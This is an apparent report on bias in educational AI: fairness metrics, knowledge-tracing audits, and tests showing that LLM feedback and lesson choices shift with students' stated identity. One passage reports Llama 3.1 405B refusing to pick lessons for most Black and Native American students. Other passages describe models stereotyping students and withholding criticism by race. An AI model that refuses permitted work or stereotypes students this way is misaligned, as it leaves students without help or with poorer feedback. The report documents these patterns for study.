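Suppose a dashboard flags students who seem to be struggling, and we later find out who was. Two groups have 100 students each, with 20 struggling in group 1 and 50 in group 2. In both groups, the dashboard flags 80% of the struggling students and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

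| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strugglers flagged | 16 of 20 | 40 of 50 |
| Other students flagged | 8 of 80 | 5 of 50 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 89% |
| Share of unflagged students who are struggling | 5% | 18% |

The usual measures come from three rates:

- true positive rate (or recall) = strugglers flagged / all strugglers
- false positive rate = other students flagged / all other students
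- precision = strugglers flagged / all students flagged

This software meets "equalized odds" exactly, since both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. It fails "predictive parity", which requires equal precision, meaning that a flag is equally likely to be correct in either group. A third of the flags in group 1 are wrong, compared with a ninth in group 2.

If *b* is the share of a group that is struggling, *T* the true positive rate and *F* the false positive rate, then precision, the share of flagged students who are struggling, is *bT* / [*bT* + (1 − *b*)*F*]. When *T* and *F* are the same in two groups, precision can be equal only if *b* is also the same or the software never flags anyone wrongly.

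A developer could equalize precision by giving up equal error rates. For 89% of flags in group 1 to be right while the software still catches 16 strugglers, it could wrongly flag only 2 of the other 80 students (2.5%). Alternatively, it could wrongly flag 20 of the 50 students in group 2 who are doing fine (40%), which would lower precision in that group to 67%. Either way, a student who is doing fine would be four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group 2 as in group 1.

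In a chapter for the OECD, Baker, Hawn and Lee describe a similar result for risk scores, which Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues proved in 2016. Unless prediction is perfect or both groups have the same share of students at risk, a score will have at least one of three flaws: it runs too high or too low overall for one group, its average for students who are not at risk differs between the groups, or its average for students who are at risk differs between the groups.

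So a school has to decide which errors matter most, and that depends on what a flag leads to. If recall is worse for one group, more of its struggling students go without help. Baker and colleagues point out that if precision is worse, more of the group's flagged students get help they don't need, which at best wastes their time. Recall seems more important when a flag just brings the teacher over for two minutes. But when a flag sends Ines back to an earlier grade's material, she could lose weeks if the flag is wrong.

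### Comparing whole curves

Most software estimates each student's probability of struggling and flags students above a cut-off that someone chooses. A lower cut-off catches more struggling students but wrongly flags more of the others. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that the software ranks a randomly chosen struggling student as more at risk than a randomly chosen student who is not struggling.

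Many researchers now compare groups using ABROCA, the area between the two groups' ROC curves:

ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |*R*₁(*f*) − *R*₂(*f*)| d*f*

Here *R*₁(*f*) is the share of group 1's struggling students that the software correctly flags when it wrongly flags a share *f* of group 1's other students, and *R*₂(*f*) is the corresponding share for group 2. If the curves are identical, ABROCA is 0.

Subtracting one group's AUC from the other's can hide a difference when the ROC curves cross. Suppose the software can catch half of the struggling students in group 1 without any false flags, but can only guess about the rest. In group 2, it can't catch any struggling students without some false flags, but it catches all of them by the time it has wrongly flagged half of the other students. If the curves are straight lines between these points, both groups have an AUC of 0.75, but ABROCA is 0.17.

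ABROCA doesn't show which group the software serves worse, and it depends only on how the software ranks students within each group. If the software overestimated the risk of everyone in group 2 by the same amount, their order and the ABROCA value would stay the same, but a shared cut-off would flag many more of them.

In small samples, ABROCA can also look large by chance, because it is never negative and random variation in the curves adds up instead of canceling out. In *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers (2025) proposes testing for this by shuffling the group labels many times, recalculating ABROCA each time, and counting how often the shuffled value exceeds the real one.

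Borchers then simulated how often this test would detect a real difference. With 1,000 predictions, it reached the usual target of an 80% detection rate only when the groups' AUCs differed by at least 0.1. For differences of 0.05 or less, even 2,000 predictions were too few, and the test did worse when one group was much smaller than the other. Samples of 100 to 2,000 are typical in this field, so a study that reports no bias may have been too small to detect it.

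### Early studies, from boredom to essay scores

Some of the first evidence of bias in adaptive software came from programs designed to detect students' emotions. In 2014, Ocumpaugh and colleagues tested models that used students' actions on a learning platform to estimate whether they were bored, frustrated, confused or engaged. Models trained on only urban or only rural students worked less well on the other group. A model trained on everyone was also less accurate for rural students, and one built specifically for them did better.

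Later studies found less of a problem. Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello (2019) trained similar emotion models on data from 69,174 students who used an online math platform for a school year. They grouped students by demographics and by how they used the platform. Models trained on one group worked about as well on the others, with a small advantage for models built for a single group. In 2015, Samei and colleagues also found no difference between urban and rural schools for models that analyze classroom discussion. The 2014 result may therefore reflect those particular models and schools more than rural students in general.

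Ryan Baker and Aaron Hawn collected studies like these in a 2022 review, which Baker and colleagues have since updated. Here are their counts for several kinds of group.

| Groups compared | Studies | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity (US) | 16 | Usually less accurate for Black and Latino students, with smaller differences in many newer studies |
| Gender (US) | 12 | Inconsistent; some biased against girls or women, others against boys or men |
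| Family income or status (US) | 5 | Less accurate for poorer students in four |
| Parents' education | 5 | Differences in all five, but in both directions |
| Native language | 4 | Worse for non-native speakers in three |
| Disability | 2 | Inaccuracies in both |
| Urban or rural | 2 | A difference in one |
| Military family | 1 | Less accurate for students from military families |

Baker and colleagues suggest two explanations for the smaller racial differences in newer studies. Researchers may once have left small differences unpublished, or they may now be studying a wider range of software. If the first explanation is right, the older studies make bias look worse than it was.

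Many of the studies examine software that predicts who will drop out or fail a course, or that scores essays and speech for high-stakes tests, rather than software that teaches. For example, the program that scored essays for the Test of English as a Foreign Language gave native speakers of Arabic, Hindi and Spanish lower scores, relative to human graders, than it gave other test-takers. The company responded by adding a second human grader whenever the program and the first grader disagreed substantially, and by discarding the program's score if the two humans agreed. This wouldn't work for tutoring software that makes thousands of small decisions a day, because two people can't check each one.

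The research also leaves out many groups of students. Baker and colleagues found no studies of bias by religion, age, transgender status or sexual orientation. They also found none on migrant workers' children or on any specific disability other than speech impairment. Studies often leave out indigenous students because there are too few of them in the data. Most of the research is American, and Baker and colleagues found no systematic study of racial bias in educational software in Europe.

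### Audits since 2024

Recent audits of knowledge tracing mostly find small differences. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Knowledge Tracing in Second Language Acquisition*, tested two models on data from the language app Duolingo. Between learners in developed and developing countries, ABROCA was only 0.003 to 0.015. Between people using a phone app and people using the website, it was as high as 0.04, and the models were usually less accurate for the website users. So the largest difference was by device, which few audits would think to check. (One of their results looks odd. For learners of French, one model's AUC was 0.855 overall but below 0.73 on every device, which is hard to explain if these are results for the same model.)

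Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, ran a much larger audit of four neural networks for knowledge tracing. Their main dataset had 15.9 million answers from 118,971 students on Eedi, a math platform. They compared students eligible for free school meals or similar British support with those who weren't.

Three of the models had an overall AUC of 0.757 to 0.765, but their AUC was about 0.018 lower for poorer students than for the others. Given 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, a model would pick the wrong one about two more times for poorer students. ABROCA, the area between the two groups' ROC curves, was 0.018, higher than in any of 200 random shuffles. By gender, it was 0.003 or less, which could easily be chance.

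The fourth model also estimated each question's difficulty. It was the most accurate and the most unequal, with an AUC of 0.807 and a gap of 2.3 points. When Dang and colleagues removed the difficulty estimates, its accuracy and ABROCA both fell to about the level of the other models.

Dang and colleagues conclude that disadvantaged students "pay part of the bill" for the extra accuracy. That seems too strong, because overall AUC rose by more than 4 points and the gap grew by half a point, so the better model almost certainly predicted the poorer students' answers better too. The result is like the unequal-benefit case that Karumbaiah and colleagues gave teachers. Dang and colleagues suggest that a company whose software fails an audit could go back to the older model. Here, that would be leveling down, since it would narrow the gap by making predictions worse for both groups.

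The Eedi gap looks larger when measured by error rates. With a cut-off of 0.5, at least one error rate differed by about 9 percentage points between the two groups in all four models. Some of this gap probably comes from the same conflict as in the dashboard example, because the poorer students got 53% of questions right and the others got 60%. Models that reflect this difference accurately will tend to have unequal error rates.

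The models may have ranked the poorer students' answers less accurately because they had less data on those students, who averaged 148 answers each in the test data, compared with 180 for the others. Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, points out that measures of this kind can detect a disparity but not its cause, even with unlimited data. Comparing poorer and richer students with equally long records could test this explanation. If the gap disappeared, giving poorer students more time on the platform might be enough to fix it.

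Differences can also be larger on particular topics than on average. For the most accurate model, ABROCA between poorer and richer students was 0.122 on the worst of 195 math skills, about five times the overall figure. But each skill had far fewer answers, and chance alone would have produced a median ABROCA of 0.018 across skills, compared with the actual median of 0.029. At most 39 skills showed a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

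Dang and colleagues also audited the same four models on data from the Open University. The models were less accurate for women, with an ABROCA of 0.015 to 0.019, but neighborhood poverty didn't matter. These results depended on the score that counted as a correct answer, which they had set at 70 out of 100. At 60 there was no significant gender difference, and at 40, the university's pass mark, there were differences by both gender and neighborhood poverty.

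These results don't really contradict the audits that found no bias. A gap of two points is close to "about equally accurate", and Dang and colleagues could tell it apart from chance only because they had millions of answers. They don't claim that it harms students, which would take a study of the decisions the software makes. (Even a gap of zero wouldn't rule out harm, as the simulation by Tschiatschek and colleagues showed.)

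### Should the software know a student's group?

If software is less accurate for some groups of students, developers might add each student's group to its input data, or they might prevent the software from receiving or inferring that information.

The case for blindness is that two students who give the same answers should get the same estimate. If the software has learned that students of Ines's ethnicity tend to score lower, it may give her a lower starting estimate than Tom, and she will have to do better than him to reach the same estimate. Baker and colleagues describe how models can become more accurate by predicting lower grades for some groups, which helps perpetuate past inequality.

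Withholding students' demographics from a model is especially appealing when the school's records are biased. Suppose a school writes up fights involving students of one race and ignores the same behavior in others. A model given students' race will learn to predict more violence from the first group. Its predictions will also look accurate, because the school will check them against the same records.

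The case for telling the software which students are English learners is that the same evidence can mean different things for different students. Suppose 60% of fluent English speakers who answer math questions slowly are struggling with the math, but only 30% of English learners who answer slowly are, because many of them are taking longer to read. If two-thirds of the slow students are fluent, a model without this information will give every slow student a 50% chance of struggling. That is too low for the fluent students and much too high for the English learners. A model with the information could give each group the correct estimate.

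These arguments are about different situations. Slow answers mean different things in different groups, while the difference in recorded fights comes from what adults chose to write down. The software can't distinguish these situations, so someone who knows where the data came from has to.

In experiments, demographic data has often helped models predict students' results less than one might expect. Tomasevic and colleagues found in 2020 that it barely improved predictions for Open University students once a model had their grades or activity. The same year, Renzhe Yu and colleagues found that including students' backgrounds in a model of college grades could do harm, because the model then wrongly predicted that poorer students and students from several racial groups would do worse than others. This effect weakened when the model used only survey answers and students' clicks in the course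 software.

Hiding students' groups from a model doesn't guarantee equal accuracy, though. The models that Dang and colleagues tested received only questions and answers, never a student's income or gender, and were still more accurate for some groups than others. For each of the four models, Dang and colleagues then trained a second network to predict a student's group from the model's internal state, and trained the model to make that prediction harder. On Eedi, the second network's predictions ended up no better than chance, but the accuracy gap, measured by ABROCA, barely changed.

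They also tried using group data only during training, by giving each answer the weight

*w* = *P*(group) × *P*(answer) / *P*(group and answer)

where "answer" means right or wrong. This gives more weight to combinations that are rarer than they would be if the groups did equally well. At the rates in the Eedi test data, a right answer from a poorer student would count about 11% more than usual, and a wrong one about 12% less. This barely changed ABROCA either. In the Open University data, one model's gender gap did nearly vanish when the second network was involved, but its AUC collapsed from 0.839 to 0.711.

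Corrections have worked elsewhere. Baker and colleagues describe a Chilean university whose dropout model was less accurate for women and for students from private high schools. Researchers tried several techniques and made it more equitable. It isn't clear why they succeeded, and a developer would be unwise to assume a standard correction has worked without testing it.

Building a separate model for each group has had mixed results too. It helped rural students in the 2014 emotion study but made only a small difference in Jensen and colleagues' study. In 2019, Loukina and colleagues built separate models for test-takers from six countries, which increased the differences between groups. Separate models also leave the smallest groups with the least data, and someone has to decide which model to use for a student who is rural, disabled and still learning English.

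It seems best to leave race and gender out of an AI tutor's predictions unless a developer can show that including them corrects a specific error. The case for including language status is stronger, because it is directly related to how a student reads a question. Even if a company leaves out all three, it still needs the data to check whether its predictions are equally accurate across student groups.

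### Why so few people check

In a review of roughly 250 studies of AI-generated test questions and AI scoring, only one study had looked at whether the results were biased against certain students. A columnist for The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, heard about the review at a conference on educational measurement and wrote about it in April 2026. The figure doesn't cover AI in education as a whole, so it doesn't show how often researchers audit adaptive tutors.

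That figure may also be too low for studies of automated scoring. John Whitmer, who called the omission a "big miss" in the column, later co-wrote a review that found more testing. That review, *Evaluating the Landscape of Automated Scoring with GenAI* (Li, Kurimchak et al., 2026), examined 107 studies published since January 2023. About 55% mentioned fairness, but only 12 studies (11.2%) tested it. The two reviews may have covered different studies or counted different things as a test.

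Researchers often lack the data to check whether software is equally accurate across student groups. To compare its performance, they need to know which group each student is in, and privacy rules can prevent them from finding out. Baker and colleagues describe a common American case in which researchers need parents' consent if they collect demographic data but no consent if they don't. The easiest way to run a study is therefore to leave out the data needed to check for bias. Some countries are considering stricter laws that could prevent companies from collecting this data, or from keeping it long enough to find out how students did.

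The worries behind such rules are reasonable. For *Three Paradoxes to Reconcile to Promote Safe, Fair, and Trustworthy AI*, Slama, Toutziaridi and Reich (2024) interviewed a seven-member working group of educators and others about recording tutoring sessions. Several wanted access to demographic data, partly to see whether tutors treat students differently by race. But they also wanted assurances that nobody would use the data to promote bias, and a minimum group size for published results so that readers couldn't identify individual students.

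A minimum group size protects the students who are easiest to identify, but it also hides results for the smallest groups, which researchers already know the least about. Pooling data from many districts would help, because a group with four students in one school might have four hundred across a state.

When demographic data is optional, a lot of it is missing. On Eedi, 71% of students had no record of whether they were eligible for free meals, so the audit compared only the other 29%. If schools that keep good records also use the software differently, the gap among those 29% could be larger or smaller than the gap among all students.

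Companies also have little reason to check their products for bias. If a company publishes a flaw, competitors can use it in their sales pitches, and the company risks bad press or a lawsuit. Baker and colleagues would require companies to publish bias checks for educational algorithms with more than perhaps 1,000 active users, and would give some protection from liability to companies that collect the necessary data and follow good security practices.

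Under a requirement like that, companies would no longer benefit from not checking, but 1,000 users may be too few for a useful result. If 3% of them have a particular disability, the company would be judging its software on 30 students. In the Open University data, Dang and colleagues had 327 disabled students in their test set, with about seven predictions each, and found no significant difference. That could mean the models work equally well for disabled students, or that there were too few predictions to detect a difference.

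Companies might not need to hold the sensitive data themselves. School districts already know many students' race, language status and disabilities. A district could match the software's predictions to its own records, compare accuracy across groups and send the company only the totals for each group. The district would need someone who can do the statistics and a contract that gives it the predictions.

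## Personalizing by identity and culture

A teacher can also tell a language model about a student's background on purpose. Many teachers, including 23 of the 55 at the Stanford summit, want material that reflects their students' cultures, and a model can't write it without knowing something about the students. But the same information can lead the model to stereotype them. Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to explain subjects to students it knew only by a label. Its explanation of border security suggested that a Hispanic student might have personal connections to the topic, but it didn't suggest this for any other race or ethnicity. GPT-4o used apples and oranges to explain exchange rates to a low-income student, and international business to explain them to a high-income student.

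### How a label changes what a model writes

A language model writes its reply one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates how probable every possible next piece is, given all the text so far, including the software company's instructions, the teacher's request, the student's essay and the beginning of the reply. The software then picks a piece, usually with some randomness. If the teacher adds "The student is Hispanic", that sentence becomes part of the text and can make some words, such as "family", more likely and others less likely throughout the reply. Nothing in this procedure separates details that are relevant to the task from those that aren't. A model can learn that difference only in training, and it may not have learned it.

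Even when a teacher doesn't state a student's demographic group, the student's name, zip code and way of writing carry similar information. Weissburg and colleagues cite research in which models inferred students' demographics from their essays.

Researchers look for these effects with a counterfactual test. They change only the student's stated identity and see whether the output changes. One pair of replies isn't enough, because two replies to the same request can differ by chance.

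### Comments on the same 600 essays

*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) is the most detailed test of this kind for writing feedback. The researchers used 600 persuasive essays by eighth graders. Half were letters to a principal about required community service, and half argued that the "Face on Mars" is a natural landform. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3.3 70B and Llama-3.1 8B) commented on each essay in the role of a middle school English teacher. The prompt either gave no information about the student or included one sentence saying, for example, that the student was Black, was female, had a learning disability or was unmotivated. For most labels, the researchers also tested a contrasting label, such as White, male or motivated.

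They then looked for words more common in the labeled feedback than in the comparison feedback. If a word makes up a share *p* of one set of comments and *q* of the other, its log-odds ratio is log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] − log[*q*/(1 − *q*)]. They adjusted this ratio to keep rare words from dominating, and took the 20 most distinctive words that were significant in more than one model. They measured what share of the feedback came from each list, leaving out common words like "the" and words from the essay topics.

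| Label | Some words from its list | Share of feedback with no label | Approximate share with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| English language learner | spelling, verb, apostrophe | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Learning disability | let's, shorter, simpler | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| Black | powerful, experience, systemic | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Hispanic | family, cultural, English | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Asian | respect, academic, polished | 2.4% | 3.9% |
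| Female | love, feel, empathy | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| Unmotivated | let's, great, interesting | 5.8% | 10.1% |
| Low achievement | should, grammar, unclear | 10.6% | 13.0% |

The words that became less common matter at least as much. Feedback for students labeled Black, Hispanic or Asian used "evidence" and "claim" less than feedback for White students did. The word "unclear" also appeared less often in feedback for Black and Asian students, although the essays were identical. Tan and colleagues call this a combination of too much praise and withheld criticism. Some comments were strange. GPT-4o advised an Asian student to capitalize "I" as a sign of self-respect, and GPT-3.5 told a Hispanic student that their cultural background might shape how they saw a "discovery", apparently the one on Mars.

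Labeling a student White also raised the share of words from the Black list by about a third, so any mention of race seems to prompt some talk of identity.

Some increase in the table was almost guaranteed, because the researchers chose each list of words from the same feedback in which they then counted them. For race and gender, only 24 to 38% of the top words appeared for both assignments, although many of the others were near-synonyms. No student received these comments, so nobody knows whether the softer ones would have led to worse revisions. A student who hears that her story is powerful may work harder on it, but she can't fix an unsupported claim if nobody points it out.

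The models probably learned some of this from people. The Hechinger Report notes that human teachers can also soften criticism for students from certain backgrounds.

When the researchers gave only a name, such as Lakisha or Juan, the effects were smaller and less consistent. That is somewhat reassuring for teachers who never label students in their prompts, but a feedback tool connected to school records could receive a student's race or disability without the teacher mentioning it.

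### Gender in the prompt and in the essay

In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026) tested gender cues on six models: GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3 8B and two versions of DeepSeek-R1. They used 600 student essays and converted each piece of feedback into a list of 3,072 numbers representing its meaning, to measure how much two pieces differed.

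One experiment identified the author in the request as John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school, or Alex at a mixed school. The difference between John and Emily was small for GPT-5 mini (0.20 standard deviations), medium for GPT-4o mini (0.62) and large for Llama 3 8B (1.19). The other three models showed no detectable difference. However, the cue combined gender with school type, and a model might reasonably associate single-sex schools with a certain kind of student.

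The other experiment swapped gendered words inside the essays. Changing male words to female ones shifted the feedback of all six models by 0.26 to 0.29 standard deviations, while changing female words to male ones had no detectable effect. Du and colleagues see this as evidence of a deep asymmetry, but the two kinds of swap used different essays (300 with male words and 300 with female ones), and some swaps changed the facts. One essay about the Seagoing Cowboys, a real group who tended livestock on ships after the Second World War, became an essay about "Seagoing Cowgirls". Feedback on that version will mention cowgirls even if the model treats boys and girls alike.

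Their check for randomness is also puzzling. When GPT-5 mini commented twice on the same unaltered essays, the two sets of feedback were 0.161 apart, the same as after shuffling. Two comments on one essay should be more alike than comments on different essays, so the test may be comparing the two sets as a whole rather than essay by essay.

The researchers also read samples of the feedback and found that girls got more exclamations and direct instructions, while boys got more suggestions they were free to ignore. However, GPT-4o mini's scores for language that supports a student's autonomy were close, at 28 for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex, whose gender was not stated.

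### Choosing lessons and writing behavior plans

Labels can also affect which lesson a student gets. Weissburg and colleagues gave models explanations of a subject at several levels of difficulty and asked them to choose one for a student with a given label. They also had the models write their own explanations. Across nine models and 27 labels, the differences were largest for income and disability and smallest for race and gender.

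The direction wasn't consistent. GPT-4o chose easier news articles for female students than for male ones, and harder articles for physically disabled students than for able-bodied ones. When it wrote the explanations itself, both patterns reversed. A developer who told it to aim higher for disabled students might therefore fix one task and make the other worse. (The scores are standardized, so they don't show how many grade levels separated the students.)

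Llama 3.1 405B refused to choose more than 90% of the time for Black and Native American students and less than 20% of the time for everyone else. Refusing avoids a stereotype but leaves those students without a lesson.

These were general-purpose models with no school product built around them. Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that reviews technology for children, tested four assistants made for teachers: Gemini in Google Classroom, Khanmigo's Teacher Assistant, Curipod and MagicSchool. It rated them a moderate risk overall.

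The most worrying results were about behavior plans. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) reports that the testers gave Gemini and MagicSchool the same prompt, about an aggressive student who struggled with reading, 50 times with names that suggest a white student and 50 times with names that suggest a Black student. Gemini's plan for Annie emphasized calm responses and consistent positive reinforcement. Lakeesha's plan called for "immediate" responses to aggression. Kareem's mentioned neither positive reinforcement nor how to respond to aggression.

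Three plans could easily differ by chance, and Chalkbeat doesn't report how often each kind of advice appeared. Google and MagicSchool both said they couldn't reproduce the findings, although Google turned off its shortcut for writing such plans while it did more testing.

A teacher would struggle to settle the disagreement from experience. In *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025), Robbie Torney, who directs AI programs at Common Sense Media, says the plans for Black students looked pretty good one at a time. If a tool recommended positive reinforcement in 80% of plans for one set of names and 60% for another, that would be 40 plans against 30 in a sample of 50 for each set. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about three times in a hundred. A careful tester could barely detect the difference, and a teacher who writes four plans a year could not.

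### Tests of newer tutors

The most recent of these audits, *EduFair-Bench* by Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026), covers five models acting as tutors in math, physics and chemistry. The newest of these models is GPT-5-mini, from 2025. None of these audits covers a model released in 2026, so it's unclear whether the best current models do better.

Another model played the student, and the researchers told each tutor the student's gender, family income, first language or immigration background. A separate model judged whether the tutor spotted mistakes, withheld the answer, broke the problem into steps, offered a usable next step and corrected errors in a suitable tone. For each pair of labels, the researchers calculated how consistently the scores favored one of them, from 0 if the differences balanced out to 1 if they all went the same way.

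The largest gaps were by students' first language in physics, averaging 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 0.21 for GPT-5-mini. Gaps by gender and income were generally smaller.

Some gaps of this size could be due to chance, because the averages include the size of each gap but not which label scored higher, so chance differences don't cancel out. GPT-5-mini answered only 150 physics questions. By chance alone, its average gap would be about 0.08 if the two students' scores differed on every question, but about 0.18 if they differed on only 20. The researchers' threshold of 0.10 for a meaningful gap therefore looks too low for measures on which a tutor nearly always gets the same score.

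Training a model to tutor didn't reliably reduce the differences in how it treated students. In physics, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to tutor varied less between students in its tone than the original (0.16 instead of 0.29) but more in how well it spotted mistakes (0.21 instead of 0.15). Llama-3.1-8B hardly reacted to stated labels but had one of the largest gaps when the only clue was the student's name. A company that tests its tutor only with labels could miss that gap.

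### When should feedback differ?

All of these studies treat a change in the output as a warning sign, but personalization is supposed to change the output when a detail about the student matters. A tool that ignored everything about a student would pass every counterfactual test, but it would be useless to a student who can't follow its comments.

Suppose Ines writes one of the Mars essays. In one case, her teacher tells the model that the author is Hispanic. In the other, Ines writes at the top of the same essay that she is learning English. Here is what might justify different feedback in each case.

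| Change in the feedback | The author is Hispanic | The author is learning English |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler wording, or a translation | Not justified, since she may be fluent in English and speak no Spanish | Justified if it helps her understand, in a language she reads |
| More comments on grammar | Not justified | Justified if the errors are there and her teacher wants her to practice them |
| Fewer comments on evidence | Not justified | Rarely justified, since she needs to learn to argue too |
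| A suggestion to write about her culture | Not justified for an essay about Mars | Not justified for an essay about Mars |

The models did poorly by this standard. Weissburg and colleagues found that all the models they tested often answered the Hispanic student in Spanish, though the request was in English. In *Marked Pedagogies*, the English-learner label led to more comments on spelling and verbs and fewer on arguments and evidence. A teacher might want that for a student who arrived last month, but schools give the same label to students who are nearly fluent. The label doesn't show which kind of student Ines is, and her actual errors are visible in her writing without it.

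The same distinction helps interpret the gaps in *EduFair-Bench*. A tutor may be right to use shorter words for a student with another first language, but it fails her if it misses her mistakes in physics. Zhao and colleagues measured abilities such as spotting mistakes.

A fairer version of the counterfactual test would check both kinds of detail. The feedback should stay about the same when the tester changes a detail that shouldn't matter, and change only in ways a teacher specified beforehand when the tester adds one that should. For Ines, the wording could get simpler while the number of comments on evidence stayed the same. Tan and colleagues similarly think some adaptation may be better than "blindness" to students' differences, but they want companies to be open about the teaching approach behind it.

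Teachers can describe what a student needs instead of naming the group the student belongs to. A model is less likely to stereotype when told "Explain any grammar terms you use" than when told "She is an English learner". Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* similarly advises teachers to share students' learning needs, and MagicSchool tells teachers to leave out names.

Leaving culture out of a prompt is harder when the teacher wants culturally relevant material. It also has a drawback, since Weissburg and colleagues cite evidence that students, especially those from marginalized groups, do better with teachers they can relate to. The teacher could instead supply the details herself. For example, she could ask for a problem about prices at a particular market where her students' families shop, and list the prices. The model can then use those facts and rely less on assumptions about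 Hispanic families.

### Asking students what they like

Teachers can ask students about their interests instead of guessing about their culture, but the model still has to match the interest to the lesson. One chatbot suggested Minecraft for a lesson on circles. Many students love the game, but Aniefuna points out that it would have been perfect for arrays and fractions.

That case appeared in coverage of research that Walkington, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?*. They recorded seven teachers using GPT-4o to rewrite 143 seventh-grade math problems around interests such as food, sports and music. The teachers then assigned the problems to their classes, where 521 students took part in the study.

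On a scale from 1 to 5, students gave the personalized problems an average of about 2.5, both for how interesting they were and for how well they matched the students' interests. The students didn't rate the original problems, which might have scored even lower. Many wanted more specific references but disliked ones that didn't match their own interests. For example, a problem about Roblox didn't much interest a student who didn't play it.

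In *Mathematics Teachers Interactions with a Multi-Agent System for Personalized Problem Generation*, a related 2026 study, one student proposed that students enter their own interests. Another objected to the whole idea: "I don't want to like math, this feels awful."

### What it costs teachers to fix the output

After their first requests, the teachers in Walkington and colleagues' study sent 415 more to fix the problems they received. One problem had seventh graders buying curtain rods, another involved half a coin, and a problem about a plane became one about a car that broke the speed limit. Teachers also removed a scenario that tracked a person's weight, and asked for an influencer with "no PR issues".

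Each problem took about four minutes to rewrite, so one new version of a ten-problem assignment would take 40 minutes. The researchers had hoped for four versions of each problem, which would take more than two and a half hours, but soon found this unrealistic. A separate version for each of 30 students would take 20 hours. These times could be different in an ordinary planning period, because the teachers in the study had been trained, worked beside researchers, and explained their choices aloud.

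The time this takes affects which students benefit. A teacher with time for only one or two versions will sensibly choose interests that many students share, so a student who asks for harp seals, as one did, gets soccer again. Letting students request problems directly from the model would solve that, but then nobody would check the problems for things like the curtain rods, or for more serious faults.

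Teachers also have to repair AI feedback. Yin, Karumbaiah and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Breaks, Teachers Repair*, held focus groups with 26 K-12 teachers in the Midwest. Some described automated feedback that contradicted what they had taught, marked synonyms wrong or penalized creative answers. They then had to explain to students which comments to ignore. One said it was more work, because "I'm correcting the AI's feedback too". Yin and colleagues didn't measure the extra time. The teachers' accounts of grading and feedback came mostly from experience, but many of the other problems they discussed were ones they expected and had not seen.

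Teachers also need to know what to look for when they fix a tool's output. Torney shares Shuller's concern about tools that give struggling readers easier texts, and worries that new teachers might rely too heavily on these tools. An expert can spot the curtain rods in a single problem, but even she can't tell from one student's feedback that a tool criticizes Black students less. That pattern shows up only across many students' feedback, so a company or school district has to check for it.

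## Whether personalized tools narrow achievement gaps

A tool could predict every group's answers equally well, comment on essays evenhandedly, and still teach some groups more than others. To find out whether it does, researchers have to compare what each group learns with the tool and without it. Most trials of AI tutors have measured only whether students learn more on average. A few have measured which students learn more, but several of those were too small to give a clear answer.

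### What a trial has to measure

In a randomized trial, researchers use chance to decide which students get the tool, so students with and without it are similar at the start. The difference between their average scores at the end is the tool's average effect. The tool's differential effect is its effect on one group of students minus its effect on another, which statisticians call an interaction between treatment and group.

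Here is an invented trial with 400 students. Half of them started the year behind, and half of each group got the tool.

| Students | Score without the tool | Score with the tool | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started ahead | 70 | 79 | 9 |
| Started behind | 50 | 55 | 5 |
| Gap | 20 | 24 | |

The same results as an equation are:

score = 70 + 9 × *tool* − 20 × *behind* − 4 × *tool* × *behind*

*Tool* is 1 for students who had the tool, and *behind* is 1 for students who started behind; both are 0 otherwise. Both groups gained, but the interaction of −4 means the gap between them grew by 4 points. A report that gave only the average effect, 7 points, would be accurate but would not show that the gap grew.

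The trial would also measure the interaction much less precisely than the average effect. If scores within each group had a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average effect would run from about 4 to 10 points, which would be clear evidence that the tool works. But the interval for the change in the gap would run from 10 points wider to 2 points narrower.

This happens because the average effect uses data from all 400 students, and chance errors in the two groups partly cancel out. Each group's gain uses data from only 200 students, and subtracting one gain from the other keeps the errors in both. The researchers would need about 140 students for an 80% chance of detecting the average effect, and about 1,760 for the same chance of detecting the 4-point difference. With two groups of equal size, a difference in gains as large as the average effect takes four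 times as many students to detect as the average effect does, and a difference half as large takes sixteen times as many.

Researchers sometimes report that a tool had a statistically significant effect in one group but not in another, without calculating the difference between the two effects. This doesn't show that the effects differ, because the second group may just have been smaller or more varied. Testing many groups can also suggest differences that don't exist. If a tool works equally well for everyone and researchers run ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference.

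A trial that finds no significant difference between groups is reassuring only if its results also rule out a difference large enough to matter. If a trial never compares the groups, it gives no evidence about the gap.

### Three trials from before chatbots

One of the best results for students who were behind came from ASSISTments, an online math platform. In 2016, Jeremy Roschelle and colleagues reported a trial of 2,850 seventh graders in 43 Maine schools. Some schools used ASSISTments for math homework, so students got immediate feedback and teachers got reports on their work. The others kept their usual homework. Students in the ASSISTments schools scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on a standardized test at the end of the year, and students with low earlier achievement gained the most. The research institute SRI International ran the trial with the software's developers, and the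 U.S. Department of Education funded it.

In a study published in 2019, Karthik Muralidharan and two colleagues tested Mindspark, software that sets work at a student's measured level instead of their grade level. They held a lottery among 619 students in Delhi for free places in an after-school program that combined the software with small-group teaching. After four and a half months, the winners scored 0.37 standard deviations higher in math and 0.23 higher in Hindi than the students who lost the lottery.

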